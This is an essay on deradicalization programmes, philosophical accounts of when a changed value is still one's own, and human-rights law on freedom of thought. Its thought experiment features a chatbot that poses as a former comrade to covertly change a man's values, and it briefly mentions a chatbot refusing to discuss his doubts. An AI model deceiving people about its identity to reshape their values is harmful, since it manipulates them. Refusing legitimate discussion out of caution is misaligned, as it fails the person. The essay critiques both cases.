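# AI in rehabilitation and deradicalization: when changing someone's values is legitimate

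## What deradicalization and rehabilitation programmes try to change

A rehabilitation programme works with people who have offended to lower the chance that they offend again. Deradicalization programmes are rehabilitation programmes for people who have supported or committed political violence. Their staff, who may include psychologists, clerics, social workers and former members of violent movements, work in prisons, in the community after release and, in a few countries, in dedicated centres. Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Indonesia, Sweden and Germany have all run such programmes. Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme is small. It had fewer than 10 participants in its first financial year, 2016/17, and 199 in 2025/26, according to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025, updated May 2026).

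### Four possible targets

Suppose a court has convicted a 24-year-old man of passing bomb-making instructions around a neo-Nazi chat group. His behaviour changes if he stops posting and leaves the group. A factual belief changes if he gives up the idea that the government is secretly replacing the native population, a claim that evidence can count against. A value changes if he stops thinking that immigrants' lives matter less than his own, or that killing civilians is justified for a political end. His identity changes if he no longer sees himself as a soldier in a movement. This may be the hardest of the four to change, since his friends are probably in the movement.

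Value change here means a lasting change in what a person cares about or thinks right, as distinct from a change only in factual belief or behaviour. In practice, programmes target several of these at once. *Intervening Effectively with Terrorist Offenders* (Dean, 2012) describes two courses piloted by the prison and probation service for England and Wales, where Dean was head of extremism work in the interventions group. In the Healthy Identity Interventions, a facilitator meets an extremist of any cause one-to-one and asks whether his commitment to the group really meets his needs and lets him be the person he wants to be. Al-Furqan, for Islamist offenders, takes participants through 20 key texts of Islamic scripture on violence and puts each back in its original context. It covers what a text originally meant, which is largely a question of fact; when violence is legitimate, which is a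 question of value; and what a good Muslim owes to his non-Muslim neighbours, which comes close to identity.

### Deradicalization, disengagement and desistance

Deradicalization is giving up the beliefs or values that justify political violence. Disengagement is leaving a violent group or giving up violence, whether or not beliefs change. Desistance, a criminology term, is the process by which a person stops offending and does not start again. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *A-Z of key research messages* (2024) notes that this process can be gradual and non-linear, so supervisors have to think about how to handle relapses.

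Officials and scholars don't keep to these senses. The Home Office uses "desist" for stopping terrorist activity and "disengage" for moving away from the ideology, so a British official who reports disengagement means something close to what most scholars call deradicalization. *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* (Boucek, Rabasa and colleagues, 2011) uses a much more demanding definition of deradicalization, which requires the person to embrace mainstream values as well. Our 24-year-old could meet the narrow definition but not this one if he came to reject all violence but still wanted a country run in a way that most voters find repellent.

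Each of these results can occur without the others. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) recounts how leaders in Colombia demobilised whole armed groups, and some of the fighters went home as attached to the group's aims as before. In Northern Ireland, the Early Release Scheme that followed the 1998 peace agreement made a prisoner's freedom depend on his own conduct and on his group's ceasefire. The help he got afterwards was mostly money, training and work, and nobody required him to change his mind about a united Ireland. Some people take part in terrorism for money or because they enjoy violence, and may have no ideology to give up.

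So a programme's designers have to choose, and there are decent reasons to choose the smaller aim. Dean defends it on grounds of liberty, saying that the service's job is to prevent offending "rather than to police thought", and that staff may challenge a belief only where it supports terrorist violence. Even then, they invite the person to weigh alternatives alongside his own view and do not attack it directly. There is some tension here, because Dean says the approach does not seek to undermine anyone's beliefs or values, but also that it aims to raise doubts about violence. Work on identity, too, affects much more than the beliefs that license violence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization* gives a more practical reason, that changing a prisoner's whole outlook is exceedingly difficult and disengagement is likely the more realistic outcome. Horgan and Braddock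 add that many people who leave terrorism keep their views, and that a change of view may not be necessary for a low risk of return.

Boucek and colleagues argue that programmes should try to change militants' beliefs as well as their behaviour. A militant who stops only because it benefits him may take up arms again when circumstances change, and a change of belief gives him a further reason not to. Data on reoffending could in principle settle that claim. They also argue that if enough ex-militants renounce the ideology, it will lose credibility with everyone else. This gives a government a reason to want a militant to recant that is unrelated to how dangerous he is.

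### Compliance, identification and internalisation

Suppose the man tells his probation officer that he now thinks the violence was wrong. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes that might explain such a statement: compliance, identification and internalisation (*Processes of opinion change*, 1961; reprinted in Sereno and Mortensen, *Foundations of Communications Theory*, 1970).

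In compliance, a person goes along to get a reward or avoid a punishment that the other party controls. He learns to say the expected thing, whatever he privately thinks. In identification, he takes on a view because it belongs to a relationship that is part of how he sees himself, such as one with a mentor he admires. He sincerely believes it, but it stays separate from the rest of his values and depends on the relationship. In internalisation, he takes on a view because its content fits values he already has. It then changes his other beliefs and is changed by them, and it no longer depends on the person it came from.

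Identification makes it hard to draw a clean line between real and fake change. Kelman arrived at the idea partly through accounts of "thought reform" in Chinese Communist prisons, where prisoners adopted their captors' beliefs, including their captors' opinion of the prisoners themselves. They were not pretending, but the new beliefs never became integrated with the rest of what they valued. Internalisation, meanwhile, does not guarantee good reasoning. One of Kelman's examples is an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world.

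*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an earlier experiment that shows why an observer has trouble telling the three kinds of influence apart. Black first-year college students each heard one of four taped interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over things the listeners needed, another as an attractive person to be associated with, a third as credible, and the fourth, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. For the first, the speaker was fresh in their minds and would learn their answers. For the second, the speaker was fresh in their minds but would not learn their answers. For the third, the speaker was no longer fresh in their minds and would not learn their answers. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only on the first questionnaire, the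 attractive speaker's on the first two, and the credible speaker's on all three.

Someone who had only the first questionnaire could not have told the students apart. A probation officer is nearly always in that position, because the man answering knows who is asking and what depends on his answer. In an earlier experiment by Kelman, schoolchildren whom the experimenter pushed hard to support a speaker's position, with instructions and an assured reward, supported it most in their essays, but their attitudes shifted less than those of children with a freer choice. These experiments used students and single recordings, conditions very different from years in custody, so they point to a danger but give little evidence of its size in prisons.

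Real cases are also mixed, as Kelman stressed, and one process can turn into another. Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison, in *Deradicalization in history and psychology*, apply the scheme to deradicalization and argue that programmes generally hope for internalisation but use methods that may foster compliance or identification instead. They point to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that contradict each other. A man may start by complying, giving up violence for some outside reason, then find that his life is better and ease that discomfort by deciding that violence was wrong.

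### Two theories of rehabilitation

Much prison work is based on the risk-need-responsivity model, which Canadian psychologists developed in the 1980s. Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007) sets out its three principles. The risk principle holds that criminal behaviour is predictable and that treatment should go mainly to people at higher risk. The need principle directs treatment at "criminogenic needs", the changeable factors that contribute to offending. *Self-perceived views on offender rehabilitation in detained adolescent boys* lists the usual ones: antisocial personality and attitudes, criminal friends, trouble in the family or at school or work, a lack of constructive leisure, and substance abuse. The responsivity principle concerns how staff deliver the treatment, and it allows methods such as motivational interviewing,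 a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

The psychologist Tony Ward and colleagues objected that this model focuses only on what is wrong with people. Their alternative, the Good Lives Model, is based on the assumption that people who offend want the same things as everyone else. The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse's *The Good Lives Model of Offender Rehabilitation (GLM)* lists eleven of these "primary goods", including knowledge, inner peace, community, excellence in work, and spirituality in the broad sense of finding meaning. Each person ranks them differently. Treatment helps people find lawful ways to attain the goods they rank highest, such as through an apprenticeship or a sports team. It aims both to improve their well-being and to lower their risk of reoffending, which Ward and colleagues regard as inseparable goals.

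In the first model, the public's values set the goal, which is to reduce crime. The programme targets any of the man's attitudes that predict crime, whether or not he wants them changed. The same reasoning also protects him, because it gives the programme no grounds to change values that have no bearing on his offending.

The Good Lives Model gives the offender more of a say by letting him rank the goods he wants in life, but theorists wrote the list and the state decides which means are lawful. *How effective are interventions to improve social outcomes among offenders* describes five phases of treatment on these lines. In the first, therapist and client identify the client's goals in life, and by the fourth they have a plan to equip him with "values, attitudes, skills and resources" for reaching them, so some of the values come from the therapist. A convinced extremist may have a more basic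 objection, that he joined because the cause was just and that joining a football club instead would do nothing for that cause. Dean disagrees, arguing that even a political offender always has personal motives and that he can find status, purpose and belonging elsewhere. This may well be true of most people who join, but it treats a political conviction as a symptom, and some of them would reject that description.

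Practitioners have mostly stopped treating the two models as rivals. Safer Society (2026) teaches in its January training slides that there is no "versus" in actual treatment and that the Good Lives Model can be one way to carry out the other. The evidence behind the models is uneven. *Treatment of individuals incarcerated for sexual offenses in the German prison system* finds little sign that the Good Lives Model lowers reoffending, but some indication that focusing on strengths helps people stay in treatment.

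### From referral to exit

In Britain, people enter the programme from prison, from probation, or under one of two civil orders that ministers use against terrorism suspects. Attendance is compulsory for some of them. The Home Office warns that people under an order may face prosecution if they fail to attend, while those on licence (serving part of a sentence outside prison, under conditions) risk recall to prison for "failure to engage". The second standard is vaguer because it is unclear whether someone who attends every session but says nothing has failed to engage.

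Next, staff assess the participant. Dean describes a set of guidelines, the ERG22+, for judging factors such as his group ties, self-image and sense of threat. Staff use the same results to choose the right course for him and to report on his risk to other agencies. The supervisor and participant then draw up a plan, which they are supposed to write together and revisit as they go.

The sessions are one-to-one and may involve mentoring, theology, argument about ideology, or practical help. Their tone can be gentle, and in the Healthy Identity work participants go at their own pace. But the person running the session answers to the authorities as well as to the participant. *Offense-Related Issues in Forensic Psychiatric Treatment* describes the same conflict in secure hospitals, where staff have a duty to the patient and another to the law. Counter-terrorism police help oversee the British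 programme, and what a participant says in a session may be passed on to people outside it.

Prisoners have the most to gain from saying the right thing when officials review their progress and report on their risk. Most people detained for terrorism will eventually go free, and the authorities want to know who is disengaging because, as CREST's *Measuring change in terrorist engagement* explains, those people need less intensive supervision. Where a parole board decides on release, it will also want to know what progress the prisoner has made.

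Control continues after someone leaves prison or finishes the sessions. *Licence conditions Annex A*, a government list for England and Wales, includes bans on contact with serving prisoners that only the supervising officer can relax. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet* describes a further power for probation officers to give lie-detector tests to more serious offenders whose crimes had a terrorist motive.

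The Saudi programme, as Horgan and Braddock describe it, is similar but makes the bargain explicit. At the first meeting, detainees learn that they can enter rehabilitation and renounce their movement or face time in prison. The clerics present themselves as independent scholars, not officials, although the Interior Ministry coordinates the programme. Many detainees recant after one session, but the clerics typically keep them for several more. Those on the longer course spend six weeks with two clerics and a social scientist, and move to a more relaxed centre if they then pass an exam and a psychological evaluation. The state monitors detainees after release and holds their families financially and socially responsible for any relapse.

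### What AI adds

Dean warned that asking people to re-examine heartfelt beliefs is not "sausage making" and that it takes skilled staff, a long time and a good deal of money. An AI system needs less staff time and money for each conversation. It can talk at any hour, for as long as the person likes, and fit each reply to his history and beliefs, while doing the same for thousands of others. It can also keep a record of everything he has told it. If he suspects that officials read the record, then every time he types he is in the position of the people who answered Kelman's first questionnaire knowing their answers would be seen. One designer's choices about what to press, and how hard, would recur in every conversation, whereas a hundred human mentors would differ in their judgment and their blind spots. Developers are already working on such systems, including a chatbot that the company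 ThroughLine plans for people drawn to extremism.

We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether someone who leaves such a programme with different values reached them through his own judgment, in a way he would still approve of if he knew how others had brought the change about. The second is whether anyone who holds power over him can find this out.

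## Philosophical accounts of when a changed value is still one's own

Martin is on licence after four years in prison for storing weapons for an armed group. He believes that killing officials is justified for the group's cause. Here are four ways in which he might come to think it wrong, while still supporting the cause itself:

- A mentor tells him that she wants to change his mind. They argue every week for eight months, and she answers his objections.
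- A counsellor asks about doubts he already has, such as his unease about a driver who died in one of the attacks, and helps him think them through.
- A chatbot contacts him online, posing as a former comrade who fought in the same campaign and later gave up violence. Over eight months it wins him round.
- He breaks a licence condition and goes back to prison, where an official offers to let him out six months early if he signs a recantation. He signs to get out. He then repeats the words to his family and his probation officer, and within a year he means them.

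Martin sincerely holds the same view at the end of each version, and an interviewer at that point might not be able to tell which one had happened. Most people will still feel that something went wrong in the chatbot version, and perhaps in the deal version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competence conditions, which concern whether a person can reason and control himself, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the values he acts on are really his. Martin is competent throughout, so the dispute is about authenticity.

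### Approving of one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of the craving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on accounts of this type, the addict governs himself if he has no objection to the craving, but not if he would rather resist it.

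Martin passes this test in all four versions, provided he stands behind his new view without reservation. Frankfurt accepted results of this kind. He wrote that when a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). That passage is about moral responsibility, but De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote him making the same point about autonomy. His only other requirement is that the attitude be fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's mind. This might exclude a Martin whose new view depends entirely on his friendship with the supposed comrade, which is close to what Kelman called identification. On Frankfurt's account, once the view is integrated with the rest of Martin's thinking, the deception no longer counts against its being his own.

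But a thorough enough manipulation would produce the approval too. Someone who can change what Martin wants can presumably also change what he wants to want. Asking whether he approves of his approval raises the same doubt, and so on without end.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) adds a condition on how the approval comes about. He holds that a person is autonomous when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, other people's decisive influence can violate those constraints. The fake comrade's influence presumably would, and the counsellor's would not. But a mentor who argues well also has a decisive influence on Martin, so Dworkin needs to say which decisive influences are the bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of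 Philosophy raises this objection to every account that simply stipulates that some influences pervert a person's thinking.

### How the value came about

Mele's case for looking at a value's history rests on invented examples, two of which De Marco and Cyr quote at length. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had some qualms about his cruelty and deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally is one of the gentlest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him.

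Sally approves of her motive as fully as Chuck approves of his. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not responsible for hers. If they are right, present approval is not enough for responsibility, and something about the past must also matter.

Mele also reverses the case, which makes it similar to enforced rehabilitation. This time the psychologists give Chuck values like Sally's, and he does charitable deeds that he would once have found unthinkable. Some philosophers think he deserves praise because he does the right thing for the right reasons. Many others judge that he deserves no credit. They can welcome the change, since he has stopped killing, and still doubt that his new values are his own.

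Mele states a condition under which a person is not responsible for an act. It has four parts:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed them, so that the act now attracts him.
4. Because of this, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or the only values that would help him do otherwise are also ones the manipulators gave him.

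None of Martin's four versions meets Mele's condition, because none involves a sudden change. Even the chatbot took eight months. Its influence could still remove responsibility, since Mele presents the condition as sufficient for that and allows that there may be others. The mismatch does show that we can learn little about a slow conversation from stories about overnight brain surgery. Defenders of Frankfurt's view add that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it. New parents and religious converts report such changes, and we usually still hold them responsible for what they do next.

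The second part of the condition covers only values that Martin was responsible for having, which is awkward for anyone who wants to protect his old ones. Suppose a recruiter found him at 16, lied to him about what the other side had done and cut him off from everyone who disagreed. His belief in violence then has no better history than the view the chatbot gave him. Leaving him alone would not restore values he had arrived at freely, though this would not entitle anyone to deceive him again.

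### Whether he would disown it

John Christman also considers how a desire developed, but he lets the person judge that history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes an early version of his account, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if he did not resist its development when he attended to that process, or would not have resisted had he attended to it. His self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational, and free of self-deception.

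In a later version, given in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if he learned how he came to have it, so that he wanted to be rid of it and experienced it almost as an outside force. Christman imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activity only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is clearly in question.

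Christman's test depends on a person's attitude to the trait, given its history, and not on her attitude to the history alone. A man may think his parents brought him up too strictly and still accept the person he became. In the chatbot case, suppose Martin learns the truth about his comrade. He may feel so humiliated that he goes back to his old view. But he may also say that he will never forgive the people responsible, and that he had still been wrong about killing. Surprisingly, his new view would then be his own by Christman's test, however badly they treated him.

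Endorsement here means a person's approval of a change, given while knowing how it was brought about. Christman's test is hypothetical, but we can come close to running it by telling Martin everything about how his values were changed and asking whether he approves. Anyone running a covert programme has a reason never to do this, because it would reveal the programme to him.

The objection to Frankfurt returns in a new form, because Martin would be using his new values to judge how he got them. A thorough manipulator would make sure that he didn't mind being manipulated. Christman answers that the reflection itself must not be controlled by factors that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little chance to raise questions. This condition deals with brainwashing, but it is less clear what it implies for a man on licence, whose answers to his probation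 officer may reflect only his fear of going back to prison.

Christman acknowledges that reflection also has costs. He describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to keep that commitment, the announcement may shake the relationship. Something similar might happen to a man whose supervisors keep asking him whether he really believes what he now says.

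### Hidden influence and influence that bypasses reason

Dworkin and Christman both need a way to identify the influences that spoil a person's judgment, and theories of manipulation are attempts to supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Martin knows that his comrade wants him to give up violence, but he doesn't know that the comrade is a machine or who set it to work on him.

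This definition misses some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, even though the victim usually knows what is going on. The definition may also include too much, since a counsellor chooses which of Martin's remarks to dwell on and he may not notice. Alan Strudler's version helps with this second problem because it applies "manipulation" to influence that works *only* because the person is unaware of how it works. The counsellor could probably still help Martin if she explained her method at the first session, but the chatbot probably could not carry on as before if it told him it was never his comrade.

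Other theorists say that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as films depict them. It would not count the chatbot as manipulative, since Martin spends months weighing what it tells him. A looser reading, which includes any influence other than rational argument, covers far too much. It would count the mentor as manipulative if she asked Martin to imagine how the dead driver's daughter felt, even though the feeling she appeals to bears directly on whether the killing was justified.

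It seems better to ask whether the influence made Martin's thinking worse. This is roughly Robert Noggle's approach in his 1996 account, which holds that a manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Even if every argument the chatbot gave Martin was sound, the disguise would still matter, because it gave him made-up evidence that "a man who fought for the same thing as I did has changed his mind."

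Michael Klenk holds that influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them is enough for manipulation, even if the manipulator doesn't mean to trick anyone. If he is right, a company could manipulate Martin without lying to him, by giving him a chatbot that sends whatever messages have moved other people and never checking why they worked.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most of us would forgive him. But he only needs one fact from her, so it doesn't matter for his purpose whether she ends up with values of her own. A second example is closer to Martin's case. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates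 her into sticking to her decision. If Martin had already decided to leave his group but was wavering, a trick might likewise support a choice he had made for himself. Helping him honestly would still be better, and the example doesn't support using a trick to make the decision for him.

### When an offer of release is coercive

The official who offers Martin early release hides nothing, so any fault in the deal is probably coercion rather than manipulation. Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way that person reaches decisions.

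Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with what would otherwise have happened. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than that, and accepting an offer leaves him better off. If everyone who breaks this licence condition serves the full six months, the official is making Martin an offer. If other people go home after a few weeks and Martin stays inside because he won't sign, the official is threatening him, even if he uses the same words. On this view, whether the Saudi bargain, in which detainees can renounce their movement or face time in prison, is a threat or an offer depends on whether a court has convicted the man. If it has not, he should be free anyway, and prison is a penalty for refusing to recant.

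Michael Kligman and Charles Culver look instead at the strength of the incentive. They call an incentive coercive when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. By that standard, six months might not coerce Martin, while ten years almost certainly would. But an excellent offer can be impossible to refuse without being coercive, as when a surgeon offers a dying man a safe operation. Martin's case is more troubling because the state making the offer is also holding him, and it could release him without asking about his opinions.

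Even if the deal is fair, Martin's agreement to it can't show that the value is his, because he can't simply decide to believe something the way he can decide to sign. Six months of freedom gives him a reason to *say* that killing is wrong, but not to think so. Whatever changed his mind came afterwards, and it might have been serious thought or only the discomfort of repeating things he didn't believe. To find out whether the value is his, we would have to look at the year that followed.

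None of this counts against practical help. Cardiff University's *Extremism and the Good Life* (2023) discusses Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, a homophobic fundamentalist group, and lost almost everyone she had ever loved by doing so. When she first thought about leaving, she could not consider it properly. The post concludes that argument can't get through to people in this position unless they have something worth leaving for. If Martin gets a flat, a job and some friends outside the group whatever he ends up believing, the help makes it easier for him to think about the question, but if he gets them only when he recants, the state is rewarding him for a particular answer.

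### Punishment, treatment and persuasion

Martin agreed to talk to the mentor and the counsellor. The state could have made treatment compulsory, and there is a long debate about punishment over whether it should be allowed to. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, C. S. Lewis attacks the idea that the state should cure offenders because punishing them as they deserve is barbaric. He says the cure would be just as compulsory as the punishment but would have no natural limit. A judge can ask whether five years is more than a man deserves. If the purpose is to cure him, he stays until the experts say he is well, or until he has "grown wise enough to cheat them with apparent success". Lewis argues that ordinary people then have no standing to call his detention unjust, because it no longer depends on what he deserves.

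Lewis also saw that this could be used against people whose opinions annoy the government. He imagined a state that regarded Christianity as a neurosis and sent believers to "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound". The Spectator Australia's *Is deradicalisation 'coercion'?* (2026) raises a similar worry about the programmes under discussion in Australia since the Bondi Beach murders. It describes them as a form of conversion, though its columnist had not seen what they would contain.

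Herbert Morris reached a similar conclusion by comparing two imaginary societies, one that punishes and one that treats. According to Pomona College's *The Right to Punishment*, he argued that we have a right to be treated as persons, which involves having others respect our choices. Only the society that punishes holds a man responsible for what he chose to do, so Morris concluded that there is a right to punishment.

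Both arguments are strongest against detention that lasts until a person's views improve. They are much weaker against a voluntary course within a fixed sentence, and Lewis says that we may properly ask whether a punishment will reform the criminal. One can also believe in desert and support rehabilitation, and Adams, in *Retribution Requires Rehabilitation*, argues that Morris's retributivism calls for it. Offenders' rights probably do not depend on desert alone. Shaw, in *Justice without Moral Responsibility*, reports the retributivist claim that these rights would not survive without desert, but one could also defend a limit on Martin's detention by appealing to his liberty, or to the danger of giving officials that much power.

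Jean Hampton and Antony Duff tried to keep moral reform as an aim of punishment while respecting the offender's judgment. In *The Moral Education Theory of Punishment* (1984), Hampton points out that an animal shocked by an electric fence learns only to stay away, but a person can ask why someone put the fence there. On her view, punishment should teach an offender that the act was wrong, and he must be free to reject the lesson. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986), Duff sees punishment as an attempt to bring the offender to understand and repent of his crime, and he too insists that the offender may remain unpersuaded. According to *Punishment and Crime*, Duff's basic objection to punishing people purely as a deterrent is that it sacrifices one person for the good of others.

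On this view the state may compel Martin to hear the case against what he did, but not to accept it. The mentor's arguments would be legitimate even if attendance were compulsory, but the release deal would not be, since it penalizes him for remaining unpersuaded. The view has a problem with political offenders like Martin, who thinks the state has no right to judge him. A moral lesson from a government he regards as criminal may strike him as an insult, however politely the mentor delivers it.

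### Direct and indirect interventions

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel ask when changing another person's mind should be a legal wrong. They distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and electrical brain stimulation, from indirect ones, such as speech, which people perceive through their senses and can usually interpret and resist. They think the law should be much stricter about direct interventions, and that indirect ones become suspect mainly when they bypass people's control over their own minds.

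All four of Martin's interventions are indirect, so the distinction between direct and indirect interventions can't by itself separate the mentor from the chatbot. Neil Levy and others have questioned whether the route matters so much. Coffee acts directly on the brain and hardly threatens anyone's autonomy, while eight months of deception by a supposed friend might greatly harm it. Bublitz and Merkel can reply that a listener usually has some chance to answer back, whereas someone given a drug has none. That is a good reason to worry about drugs, but it also implies that we should worry about conversations to the extent that they remove that chance.

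Thomas Douglas, in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (2014), challenges the common view that the state may never give an offender corrective medical treatment without his consent. He argues, roughly, that we already let the state imprison serious offenders without their consent, overriding their rights to move about and to see whom they like. People who reject compulsory treatment usually say that an offender keeps his right to bodily integrity whatever he has done, but it is hard to explain why this right should be so much more robust than the others. An injection that reduces a dangerous urge may be a smaller intrusion than years in a cell. So if a crime can make someone liable to imprisonment without consent, it may also make him liable to some kinds of treatment without consent.

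One reply is that the comparison is a reason to think worse of prison. Jared Craig appeals instead to a right to mental integrity. He argues that a treatment aimed at a man's brain interferes with his capacity to think for himself, while prison confines his body. Prison plainly changes minds too, often for the worse. But harming someone's mind as a side effect is different from setting out to alter it, and critics can reasonably say that deliberate alteration needs its own justification.

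Even if Douglas is right, his argument may not extend to Martin, whose belief in violence is a conclusion he has drawn about politics. A pill that removed this belief overnight would give him no reason to think that the killing was wrong, and he would be in the same position as Chuck when he wakes up kind. Douglas's argument is about what the state may do to an offender, and it could succeed without showing that the offender's new values are his own.

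### Wanting values one does not yet have

It is also unclear who should judge a change like Martin's, since it is a betrayal by his old values and a rescue by his new ones. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how a person can move rationally from old values to new ones by working towards a value that they can't yet fully appreciate. A student may take a music course because she suspects that she is missing something in classical music. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial and indirect grasp of a good that she hopes to understand better.

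This fits the counselling version of Martin's story well. His unease about the driver is an early, confused sense that the man's life mattered, and with help he works out what follows from it. In the release deal, he aspires only to get out. But a change can be legitimate without aspiration. The mentor might persuade Martin even if he had no doubts and no wish to acquire any, and it would be strange to say that the mentor had violated his autonomy by giving him a good argument he was not hoping to hear.

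In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI and argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process and not on whether the new value is good. Her examples all concern people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks and could stop whenever he liked. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third person gradually becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them jazz videos, and Ammann treats this case as partly legitimate and partly not. The cases differ in how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

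Ammann offers this as a starting point, but Martin's case shows that the power to stop an influence isn't enough. He can block the chatbot at any moment, but if attending the mentor's sessions is a licence condition, he can't stop them without risking prison. Judged by that power alone, the chatbot would rank above the mentor, which can't be right. The power is worth little to Martin when he doesn't know what he would be stopping, so the criterion must also require that he know who is trying to change him and how. Ammann also requires that AI not prevent legitimate change. A cautious chatbot that refused to discuss politics with Martin on the night he finally wanted to talk through his doubts would also be failing him.

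### Where the accounts agree and where they part

Suppose Martin knows who is talking to him and what they want, and he can argue back or leave without penalty. Suppose too that he can still reason about the view he ends up with and change it again, and that he endorses it once he knows the whole story of how he came to hold it. All of these philosophers could then accept that the new value is his, though Frankfurt would have required less. Most of the conditions don't restrict what the value is, so a recruit to Martin's old group could in principle meet them too. The state may stop such a recruit from hurting anyone, but it can't justify rewriting his values on the ground that they were never really his.

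The accounts disagree when some of these conditions are missing. If Martin learns of the deception and keeps his new view anyway, it is his by Christman's test, but Dworkin's procedural constraints still count against it. Duff would let the state compel him to hear the argument, while Ammann's criterion counts that compulsion against the process. Courts face much the same choice when they apply the right to freedom of thought, as will anyone who turns these criteria into rules for an AI system. The accounts disagree most about the release deal, because it is open, Martin agreed to it, and he now believes what he signed. Frankfurt would consider only who Martin is now. Christman would ask what Martin would say about the deal if nobody could send him back to prison for his answer.

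## Legal rulings on forced changes of belief

A court would usually have to decide whether the state broke the law in trying to change Martin's old view, not whether his new view is really his own. International bodies have ruled on such attempts by states surprisingly rarely, and the closest American and European law concerns other matters, such as self-incrimination, free speech and product safety.

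### Holding a belief and acting on it

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most states have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It distinguishes having a belief from "manifesting" it, which means acting on it through worship, practice or teaching. States may limit the manifestation of a belief by law where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. They may not limit the freedom to have a belief, even in a public emergency, and the article forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief of his choice. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes the same distinction. So a state that has joined both treaties may imprison Martin for storing weapons, but it may not punish him for thinking that the killings were justified.

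Courts can consider whether public safety justified the state's interference with most rights, but not with an absolute right. If judges find that the state coerced Martin's belief, they can't excuse it by pointing to the danger he posed. The ruling therefore depends on what counts as coercion, which may be one reason why judges avoid the subject. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police took members of a supposed sect to a hotel, where their families kept them for about ten days to be "deprogrammed". The European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had unlawfully deprived them of their liberty, and saw no need to rule on Article 9.

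Ahmed Shaheed, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggests in *Freedom of thought* (2021) that this right has four elements: people need not reveal their thoughts, they face no punishment for them, nobody alters them by impermissible means, and the state fosters conditions in which people can think freely. He acknowledges that little of this is settled.

He divides impermissible alteration into three kinds. Coercion covers force and threats, and he notes that the UN Human Rights Committee has also counted restrictions on education, medical care and employment. Modification means changing someone's brain chemistry or function directly without free and informed consent. Manipulation works through a person's psychology while taking control of it, and for this Shaheed proposes a case-by-case assessment of four factors:

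- whether the person freely consented, knowing what he was consenting to
- whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the influence
- whether the influencer used greater power to push one view and shut out others
- whether the influence did harm, or was meant to (some of the people he consulted think that harm only makes a case worse and is not essential).

Ordinary persuasion remains lawful. The Covenant's drafters said that coercion did not extend to "moral or intellectual persuasion", and Shaheed agrees. By these factors, the mentor who argues with Martin every week is acting lawfully, at least if he agreed to see her. The chatbot fails the consent and concealment factors because it poses as a former comrade.

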